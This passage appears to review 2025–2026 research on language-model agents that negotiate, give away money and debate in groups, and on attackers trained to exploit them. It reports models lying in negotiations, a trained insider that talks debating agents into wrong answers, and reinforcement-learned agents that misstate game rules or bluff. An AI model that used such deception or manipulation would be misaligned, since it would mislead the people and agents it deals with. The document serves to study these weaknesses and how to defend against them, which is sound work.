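Manipulation often works through tone, and its effect is hard to isolate when the other party is a language model whose offers change along with its words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues separated the offers from the words in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a formula determines the counterpart's prices and when it accepts, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The table shows some of the results, with a simple program for comparison.

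| Agent | Deals closed when one was possible | Share in those deals | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

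GPT-5.4 got about half the surplus in TERMS-Bench and almost none in Microsoft's marketplace, so an agent's share depends as much on the opponent and the rules as on the agent itself. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart never retracts a concession and the two sides alternate who moves first, both of which probably help a patient agent. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 earned only about 76% of what the best possible policy would have earned in its deals.

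The tone of some counterparts' messages revealed how tough they really were, while the tone of others with the same pricing formula revealed little. All 13 models did worse when the tone was informative, even though extra information should help or at worst make no difference. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, or up to about 2.5 on a surplus of 40, and was statistically clear for nine models. According to Zhang and colleagues, warm messages led agents to concede too much.

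Most models got their lowest share when bargaining against an adversarial counterpart that used pressuring language. This counterpart also bargained harder on price, so its threats may not have caused the low shares. The models generally kept to their limits under pressure. When no price could satisfy both sides, 12 of the 13 never agreed to one.

Small concessions add up. In an extension of the benchmark, agents started with $100, traded repeatedly, and paid operating costs in each period. The five best models finished with $380 to $443. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half its runs.

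The newest models in any of these bargaining experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both predate the models of autumn 2026. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

### Being asked for money

Some counterparts ask for money and offer nothing in return. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, had one model play a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and another a savvy consumer who had won $100 in a lottery and wanted to keep it. Eight models played each other in both roles, across 280 games of up to ten turns. GPT-5.2 kept the full $100 in 65.7% of its games as the consumer, and Mixtral 8x7B in 5.7%.

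Skill at persuading was only weakly related to skill at resisting persuasion. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader but only fifth best at resisting. The rank correlation was 0.33, which is very uncertain with only eight models. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.17 in a larger tournament with 15 agents and 1,049 games. That is still too few agents to rule out a moderate link, but an owner can't assume that an agent that persuades well is also hard to fool. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was among the stronger fundraisers but gave away 30% of its own money.

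In the larger tournament, the amount given depended much more on which agent held the money than on which fundraiser asked for it. The first explained 47% of the variation and the second 2%, or 22% and 4% without the most extreme agents. Appealing on behalf of one named person instead of a group changed what the fundraisers wrote but not how much they received. The fundraisers were instructed not to threaten or deceive, so a skilled liar might influence giving more than these figures suggest.

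Results from the two tournaments seem to conflict on whether refusing protects the holder. In the smaller one, explicit refusals were slightly more common in games where the holder lost more, and requests for proof were the best sign of a successful defence. In the larger one, the agents that refused the opening request lost least. But Sadab and colleagues count any first reply that hands over no money as a refusal, which would include a request for proof. Holders under heavy pressure also have more occasions to refuse, which could explain why refusals were more common in games with larger losses in the smaller study.

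The size of the first gift strongly predicted later losses. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. A small number of test games can therefore reveal a vulnerable agent. Agents that more often gave nothing in their first reply, measured over twenty games, tended to lose less in the remaining games (correlation −0.74).

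Training made one model easier to exploit and another harder. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never declined anything. As a holder, it then gave away 84% of its money instead of 12%. They also trained a smaller model on the replies of two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. Each result comes from one model and one training recipe.

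The protected model kept every dollar in 98% of its games. That is ideal in a game where the model never benefits from giving money away, but it doesn't show that the model could tell a bad request from a good one. In the coffee-bean market, a buyer could also avoid losing money by refusing every proposal, but then it couldn't buy any coffee.

### Matching trained negotiators

The best evidence that models bargain well comes from tests against people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing an MBA negotiation course at an elite American university. In 68 completed negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 as the buyer took 60.3% of the surplus. In a job negotiation with seven terms, for which the students had just received extra coaching, the students took 53.8%, a lead that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 used extra planning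 software in all the job negotiations and half the property ones, but it also beat the students in the property negotiations without it.

This rules out the idea that language models are simply bad at bargaining, since a buyer that always accepted the first tolerable price would be unlikely to get 60% from trained opponents. The side that spoke first in these negotiations was chosen at random, whereas Microsoft's sellers always opened, which may partly explain why GPT-5 did so much better than the buyers in Microsoft's marketplace.

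But the students were not instructed to manipulate, and they faced only one model. Zhu and colleagues had also excluded models from their study that failed to walk away when no deal was possible. Some of the 13 remaining models still accepted deals worse than walking away, in up to 5% of cases for ERNIE-4.5.

When the models played each other, many of them lied. The lie rate was 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok 4. Lying was more common when price was the only issue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 50%. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share. If the study measures lie rates from 0 to 1, as it does reputation, a model that always lied would take only about 3 percentage points more than one that lied as often as its opponent. The difference in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would add less than 1 point. Ordinary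 lies therefore seem to reduce the other model's share much less than a badly handled opening price does.

### Telling an agent to push harder

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to stand up for its user. In SocialReasoning-Bench, Microsoft added instructions to consult every available source and to press for the best possible outcome. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace. If a buyer will pay at most 100 and a seller will accept no less than 60, a gain of 0.12 lowers the price by 4.80. GPT-4.1 barely improved in either task. Microsoft judged that even the best results remained well short of what a competent human representative should achieve.

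*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models acting for users on a platform with different goals, such as obtaining the users' personal data. The models did worse than a simple rule-based agent, and neither a checklist nor a protective filter closed more than a small part of the gap.

Prompts that impose a structure have had mixed results. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

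The planning software in PieArena tracks what the other side seems to want and sets new goals and tactics each round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, it raised the total surplus they found from 0.75 to 0.86 of the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5, already at 0.96, hardly changed. Pairs of students reached 0.87. The gains fit Cosentino and colleagues' diagnosis that agents can state a single trade but fail to plan over several turns. However, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself, these results don't show whether the software helps an agent defend its share of the surplus against a manipulator.

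None of these scores penalizes pushing too hard. Microsoft treats each negotiation as a single encounter, so an agent loses no points for annoying a counterpart it will meet again. Microsoft acknowledges that compromise is sometimes the right outcome, for example when scheduling a meeting with a senior executive. A prompt that raises an agent's share in the benchmark could therefore make it worse at representing a user who wants to preserve the relationship.

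## Joint problem solving with a member who argues for the wrong answer

A buyer knows that the seller wants a higher price, but agents that solve a problem together supposedly all want the right answer, so they have less reason to suspect one another. They also have to take one another's arguments seriously for the method to work. An agent with a hidden goal can take advantage of this.

### How a debate works

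In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents try to improve one another's answers. It has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and arguments.
3. Each agent reconsiders and answers again. The group repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The group adopts the answer that most agents end up with.

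The vote helps even without discussion. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time. Discussion should help further, because an agent that has made a mistake may notice it when it reads a better argument.

Discussion among honest agents adds little accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with the same agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. With Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, three rounds of debate were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was small enough to be chance. But in all three models, unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone.

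A vote corrects mistakes only if the agents make different ones. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters that three agents are worth,

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. If ρ is 0, the three agents are worth three voters, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. After twelve rounds on questions that had first divided them, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. By then, nearly all the debating groups were unanimous, so an argument that had won over one agent had usually won over all three.

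Debate can make answers worse even when every agent is honest. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* reports that accuracy sometimes fell as a debate went on, including in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

### A false sum in a group of four

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a dishonest member, called an insider, to groups of three honest agents. In one debate, the question was what Python returns for the sum of the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The right answer is 10, and the insider's task was to make the others choose 12.

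The three honest agents, A, B and C, all answered 10 in the first round. The insider wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12 and announced that the group had reached a final consensus on 12. B then switched to 12, explaining that it agreed with the insider's calculation.

In the first round, two of the three messages A received were for 10. Now that B has switched, two of the three messages A receives in the next round will be for 12 if C stays with 10, even though the group still has only one dishonest member. The same is true for C if A stays with 10. If either A or C then switches too, most of the honest agents will have the wrong answer.

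An insider with a vote would need even less. With B on its side, the vote would be tied at two each.

### How much damage one insider did

The main experiment used three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents and 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. Each group discussed a question for three rounds, then the honest agents submitted final answers. The insider's own answer didn't count, so the insider could succeed only by persuading the honest agents.

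The insider was a small model that had learned to persuade its colleagues by practising on another model that predicted their responses. For comparison, Ju and colleagues reran several earlier attacks, including one from *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026).

| Fourth member | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| No attack | 68.9% |
| Small model told to mislead, with no training | 61.0% |
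| Kraidia and colleagues' method | 56.4% |
| Strongest earlier attack, also a trained persuader | 42.8% |
| Trained insider | 25.4% |

The trained insider therefore eliminated 63% of the group's correct answers. In at least 68% of the debates, most of the honest agents ended up with the wrong option that the insider was promoting. Without further training, the insider also lowered accuracy on four other sets of questions. On medical licensing questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. On the other three sets, it fell to between 20% and 26%, about what random guessing would achieve with four or five options.

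Two features of the experiment made the honest agents easier to persuade. Their instructions limited them to one to three sentences of argument before each answer, which left little room to check a claim. One of the three was also told to be "extremely suggestible" and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. But that agent can't account for the whole result. Even if it was wrong every time under attack, the other two averaged only 38%, and they must have averaged at least 53% without an attack.

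Kraidia and colleagues, using their own method, found that a single adversary lowered accuracy by 10 to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. In the rerun, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 56.4%, a relative loss of 18%, which is within that range. They also found that an adversary was more convincing when it could pick the best of several drafts or look up documents to cite, even poor ones.

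Ju and colleagues also tested their trained insider in a number game. Three honest agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 and have ten rounds to gather at one position. They succeeded in 46% of games without an attack and 14% with the insider. Cruder insiders also did a lot of damage. One that always moved to the end of the line farthest from the others lowered agreement to 24%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the trained insider's. No position is right or wrong in this game, so it measures how easily one member can disrupt a group and provides little evidence about false beliefs.

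### Outvoting and persuading

A group can give a wrong answer even if no honest agent changes its mind. In *MADBench* (2026), three of the five agents were attackers that gave the same wrong answer, and the attack succeeded 28.3% of the time. The attackers mostly won by outvoting the honest agents, since at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one (the flip rate).

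The contrast with the 63% loss in Ju and colleagues' experiment is large, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. *MADBench*'s attackers had no training in persuasion, and the study suggests that better arguments and evidence might raise the flip rate.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vote with a decision by one agent, which first read the opinions of five peers. All six agents in a group used the same model. The experimenters instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong option. The table shows the deciding agent's percentage accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

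| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers, agent answers alone | 46.8 | 54.1 | 42.2 | 37.3 |
| 0 of 5 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 of 5 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 20.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 0.5 |

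One liar in the group did almost no harm. With two liars, GPT-4o and Claude were still as accurate as when they worked alone. Accuracy fell sharply once the liars were in the majority.

Ko and colleagues compare this with human conformity, but the wording of the task probably contributed. The prompt told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons. An agent that follows those instructions literally will report whichever answer most of its peers gave, which would explain how Gemma scored 0.5% on questions where random guessing would score about 10%.

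### What makes a false argument persuasive

Adding honest members protects a group less than Ko and colleagues' table suggests. Kraidia and colleagues found that neither more agents nor more rounds reliably protected a group from one adversary. In the number game, a single insider cut agreement within 20 rounds from 56% to 23% in groups with four honest agents, and from 49% to 23% in groups with eight. The insider had no such effect when it could communicate with only one honest agent, so the number of agents it can reach seems to matter more than group size.

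A single liar had little effect in Ko and colleagues' experiment, possibly because it sent one message to one reader, with no further exchange. A deceptive member of a debate can answer objections, and the agents it persuades repeat its claim to the others.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent explained the right answer in neutral terms, another defended a wrong one forcefully and with no sign of doubt, and a third judged which was right. In each debate, all three agents used the same model, one of five with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main score is the judge's error rate weighted by its confidence, so confident mistakes count more. For example, a judge that is wrong on three questions out of ten, and half as confident when wrong as when right, scores 18% instead of 30%.

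Judges made confident mistakes with all five models, least often when the two answers were about 90 to 120 words long. The study doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the false answer was always the forceful one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so some judges may have believed the falsehood before reading any argument for it.

*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* provides clearer evidence about confidence, from an honest debate in which three models tried to identify plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate models and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. Yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its own changes of verdict, and GPT-4.1 did so for 122. An agent that rarely changes its verdict can evidently be persuasive without being right, though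 this study didn't vary confidence separately from the rest of the message.

Batra and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B either a peer's answer or the peer's argument, but not both, and measured how the odds shifted from the model's own answer towards the peer's. The answer alone multiplied the odds by 1.8, and the argument alone by 3.7. The agents were therefore responding to arguments, not only to how many peers gave an answer. This is encouraging if the argument is sound, but it helps a liar that can make a false argument look sound.

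They also varied how the prompt described the peer. Describing the peer's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Calling the peer a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public barely changed the odds in Qwen and Llama, but multiplied them by 2.2 in Gemma. Giving more weight to a track record than to a title is sensible, but the prompt offered no evidence for the records it described.

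Length and style had less consistent effects. When Ko and colleagues had a lone liar write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on some questions about social bias, even though the text of each question contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, it fell by less than 2 points. Appeals to expertise or logic further lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B but not that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the smaller model was less sensitive to the quality of an argument.

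Liars that used a stronger model did more harm. With three liars among its five peers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 37.4% on MMLU-Pro when the liars used the 7B model and 31.3% when they used the 14B model. This 6-point gap is larger than most effects of length, but smaller than the 14 points the agent lost when the number of 14B liars rose from two to three.

Stronger models are partly protected against a member who argues for the wrong answer. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length resist persuasion better, but also become more persuasive when others can read their reasoning. Ko and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of listeners, with GPT-4o playing the liars each time. The questions are about race and ethnicity, and their text contains the answer.

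| Deciding agent | No liars | Three of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 99.5% | 88.4% | 71.7% |

Reasoning roughly halved the loss, but o4-mini still answered more than a quarter of the questions wrong when all its peers lied about a text it could read itself. Size alone is less dependable protection. In the number game, the trained insider reduced agreement among Qwen2.5-32B agents from 96% to 21%. Among Gemma-3-12B agents, agreement fell only from 94% to 75%, about the same as with an insider that chose positions at random.

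### When changing an answer is reasonable

An agent that never changed its mind would have a flip rate of zero but would gain nothing from debate. Working out what an agent should conclude if its peers are honest helps distinguish reasonable changes of mind from harmful ones.

Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time on ten-option questions, and that agents make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong options. An agent then picks any particular wrong option 3.3% of the time, so each agent that supports an option multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.7/0.033, or 21. If one peer disagrees with an agent, their two answers are equally likely to be right. If two peers independently agree on a different answer, the odds are 21 to 1 in favour of their answer over the agent's, and the agent should switch unless it has a good reason not to.

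In the example with the false sum, B had no such excuse for switching to 12. Three agents, including B, favoured 10 and one favoured 12, so the odds were 441 to 1 for 10, and B could also have added up the four numbers. Once B had switched, A would see a two-two split, and would put the odds at even if it assumed that B had reached its answer independently. But B had copied the insider, and counting opinions is misleading when one agent copies another, even if the copier is honest.

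When an agent can't check the answer to a question, following an independent majority is often the best it can do. Many of the switches in Ko and colleagues' experiment were probably on such questions. The agent had no reason to think that three of its peers were lying, and an honest majority of three would usually have been right.

An agent's explanation for switching answers is weak evidence of whether it had a good reason. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, and made them answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing anything. In Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22% of those made while reconsidering alone. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the choice it was meant to justify. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) similarly found that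 a persuaded model jumps from the right answer to the wrong one without gradually losing confidence. Neither result shows that the agents ignored the argument, because a good argument could also change an agent's mind as soon as the agent reads it.

Whether an agent should listen to its peers depends on how often they lie. On Ko and colleagues' science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 7.1 points higher with five honest peers than alone, and 5.6 points lower than alone when three of the five lied. If it met only these two kinds of group, listening would raise its average score as long as fewer than 56% of the groups had the three liars. If all five peers in the bad groups lied, the limit would be 21%. Qwen2.5-14B gained only 0.3 points from honest peers and lost 15.7 with three liars, so listening would raise its average score only if less than about 2% of groups had three liars.

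Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring both how often an agent abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. Ju and colleagues largely removed their insider's effect by training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without it, but an agent could also do this by ignoring everyone.

### Small models and questions with an answer key

Most of the agents in these debates were open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, are old by late 2026 standards. The leading models can solve problems far harder than those in MMLU-Pro, and an agent that can work out an answer for itself depends less on its peers. The leading models might not have the same advantage when only one member of a group has the facts.

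*Four Bridges* (2026) puts newer models in that position. In its game, one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. The share of runs in which the informed agent behaved deceptively ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs. Unless the informed agent disclosed what it knew, this rate was much the same whether it was deceptive or honest, so the rate is poor evidence that lies were the cause. It does suggest that strong models do badly when another agent withholds information from them.

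Multiple-choice questions also make deception easier, because they supply a plausible wrong answer and the victim only has to change one letter. In a longer task, such as writing software, tests or later steps that depend on a false claim may expose it. However, many tasks people give groups of agents have no answer key. Batra and colleagues included 700 questions without a reference answer, among them moral dilemmas and policy questions. For these, they could measure whether a peer had changed an agent's position, but not whether the agent had been right to change it.

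## Opponents trained to exploit a particular language model

In the debates, a small model trained to persuade lowered accuracy more than five times as much as one that was only told to mislead. Researchers have also trained attackers for games and negotiations. They freeze the target model and train a second model to earn as much as possible against it. They don't instruct the attacker to lie or tell it which weakness to look for.

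### One round of Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues ran their attacks in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game they built. Each of the ten rounds has ten coins, and each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent whose hand wins values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. The agents send one message each, then simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the coins are shared in proportion:

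coins received = 10 × own proposal / sum of both proposals.

Both agents see the hands and proposals before the next round.

Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors. If both cooperate, Alice takes all ten coins and earns 100 points, while Bob earns nothing and waits for a round in which his hand wins. If Bob also claims ten coins, each gets five, so Alice earns 50 points and Bob earns 5. If Bob instead convinces Alice that scissors beats rock, she claims nothing and he gets all ten coins, worth 1 point each to him. He then earns 5 points more than he would from the even split, and Alice earns 50 fewer.

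The table shows what happens over many rounds if Alice always cooperates and each hand wins half the time. Alice's points come first.

| Bob's behaviour | When Alice's hand wins | When Bob's hand wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Claims every coin | 50, 5 | 0, 100 | 25, 52.5 |
| Claims every coin, and Alice believes his lies | 0, 10 | 0, 100 | 0, 55 |

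Exploiting a cooperator therefore earns at most 10% more than cooperating, even though it can leave the victim with nothing. Two agents that always claim every coin average 27.5 each.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues first trained language models by ordinary reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model played each other, and each learned to raise its own score while treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters. They played the prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and a similar dividing game in which the players sent no messages.

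Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores started above the score for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two dividing games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma became greedy right away. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

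Small networks trained this way also end up defecting, but they start from random behaviour. The language models were partly cooperative at first, and training removed that cooperation. A company that trained an agent only on the agent's own results in such a game could unintentionally make it greedy.

Cooperators trained for joint reward earned 17.5 points a round against such greedy agents, which earned 50.6. An agent that cooperated in the first round and then claimed every coin would have averaged about 27, so the cooperators must have kept cooperating long after their opponents had started playing greedily.

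They also did worse than Alice, who earns 25 by cooperating with a Bob who claims every coin. If the agents always claimed at least ten coins between them, the two averages imply that a cooperator got only about 3.4 coins when its own hand won. Claiming all ten would have secured at least five. Lies probably didn't cause the cooperators' low claims, because the greedy agents had learned to be honest about their hands.

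### A 7B model against a frozen 120B model

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as an attacker against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker began to exploit its target after about 50 training steps, on average over three runs.

The attacker had learned to misstate which hand wins. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the attacker held scissors, the attacker would write that scissors beats rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one published exchange, it reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider whether the attacker might be deceiving it.

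GPT-OSS-120B could have caught this lie without private information, because the rules of rock-paper-scissors are common knowledge. The lie worked only because the model believed it. The greedy agents in the first experiment had little reason to learn the same tactic, since their opponents claimed every coin regardless of what they were told.

An attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano followed the same pattern, but exploitation began only after about 150 steps. Each attack took roughly 56 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and access to GPT-5 nano cost about $300. Many people who might want to exploit a widely used bargaining agent could afford that.

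There are several reasons for caution:

- Both targets ran with low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned for longer might have noticed that scissors doesn't beat rock.
- The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single training run.
- The game has only two players. A third agent might correct a false claim, or it might repeat it, as persuaded agents did in the debates.
- The attacker gained and the target lost compared with the start of training, but this doesn't show that the attacker earned more than the 50 points available from mutual cooperation.

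### A buyer trained to bargain

An attacker in a price negotiation has more to gain, because every dollar one side concedes goes to the other. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a frozen copy of itself. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, zero if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The software blocked sales below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit by confusing the seller into selling at a loss.

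Training took 60 updates, with 512 negotiations for each, or about 31,000 in all. The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. During the first 12 updates, it learned to open with much lower offers, and its share rose.
2. From updates 12 to 20, its offers were so low that many sellers walked away, and its reward stopped improving.
3. From updates 20 to 30, it opened slightly higher, and more negotiations ended in a deal.
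4. From updates 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of deals.

The researchers attribute the improvement in the last phase to better persuasion. But the opponent's offers and messages changed together, so better-timed concessions may explain part of it.

In one example, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiated for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then revealed that $56 was its maximum and paid that. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25, and then offered $30, saying it could "go no higher". The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus. The seller had also bluffed earlier, claiming it couldn't go below $30.

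The table compares the trained buyer with its untrained version and with GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning effort. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Buyer | Seller used in training | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.77 (92%) | 0.41 (75%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 (92%) | 0.18 (91%) |
| Untrained 30B model | 0.01 (73%) | −0.27 (61%) |

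In completed deals, the seller used in training kept 56% of the surplus when GPT-5.4 was the buyer and 16% when the trained model was the buyer.

The trained buyer had never trained against GPT-5.4, yet it earned more than twice as much from a GPT-5.4 seller as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer. An attacker may therefore be able to train against a freely available model and then exploit a different one. GPT-5.4 was still harder to exploit than the seller used in training. The trained buyer's reward was almost half lower against GPT-5.4, and a quarter of their negotiations ended without a deal.

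The researchers also tested the trained buyer against hostile sellers. It scored 0.70 when the seller begged, 0.50 when the seller insulted and threatened it, and 0.12 when the seller refused nearly every offer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 with the begging seller and about zero with the stubborn one. The study lists its score with the insulting seller as 0.13 in one table and 0.23 in another.

The researchers attribute other models' weaker results with begging sellers to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 less with a begging seller than with an ordinary one. Stubbornness was much more effective, even against the trained buyer, which closed only 40% of its deals with stubborn sellers. A seller that refuses nearly every offer can protect its prices, but it loses most of its sales.

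### Pushing the other side into a loss

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found in earlier tests that untrained sellers misled buyers but still got poor prices. They then trained Qwen3-8B, without step-by-step reasoning, as a buyer or a seller against a frozen copy of itself. They did not protect the target, the frozen copy, from bad deals.

One trained seller reduced the frozen buyer's average share in completed deals from 63% to −3%, so the buyer paid slightly more than its own limit on average. Because the seller asked for so much, the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. The trained agents also became less honest, although the reward depended only on the price. Among agents trained for a single role and tested in the condition they had trained in, the largest drop in honesty was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4.

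To test how much the messages mattered, the researchers removed them and left only the offers. The trained buyer's effect on the price fell from 22% of the surplus to 1%, so it had gained mainly by persuasion. The trained seller still got high prices, but in one condition it closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. Its offers set the price, and its messages seem to have helped persuade buyers to accept.

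### Steering an opponent that learns

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied targets that keep learning and so, unlike frozen ones, can adapt their parameters to an attack. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one agent, the shaper, to influence what the other learns. Both agents were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

The two agents played games of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its parameters after every game to raise its own reward. The shaper updated only after five games, using its total reward from all of them, and it could see a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn to give up points in an early game if this made the opponent easier to exploit later.

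In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent had learned to play worse than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least 1 point a round. By contrast, a player that responds well to an extortioner of the kind Press and Dyson described earns at least as much as it would from mutual defection.

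The shaper did this by cooperating often at first, then cutting back sharply. It held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and then reduced it further. Opponents that started by defecting three-quarters of the time did no better, earning 0.07 points a round. Giving an ordinary learner the shaper's extra information did not produce the same effect, so the longer view over several games seems essential.

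The same method can also help the opponent. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1. But the experiments used only one small model and simple two-choice games, in which each move was a single word or letter and the players did not converse.

Most deployed models don't update their parameters after each negotiation, but they do adapt to what happens within a conversation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this adaptation can be enough to make an agent exploitable. They trained small networks against many fixed strategies until the networks could work out an opponent's strategy during a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and respond well to it. They then froze the parameters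 of one of these networks and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort unfair cooperation from the frozen network by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

An agent that adapts only to earn more can therefore be easier to extort than one that simply retaliates. But when Weis and colleagues trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Each pushed the other to cooperate during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

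### Do the gridworld results recur?

Experiments with small reinforcement learners suggested that agents who had learned to cooperate with each other would keep cooperating with a cheat, and that the cheat would profit. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators clearly did keep cooperating and lost heavily, but the greedy agents earned only about 1% more than they would have by cooperating. The gain from cheating was larger in the dividing game without messages, where an agent that claimed everything earned 141.7 against a partner programmed always to cooperate, compared with about 128 for mutual cooperation. The cheat's profit depends heavily on the game, while the harm to the victim is more consistent.

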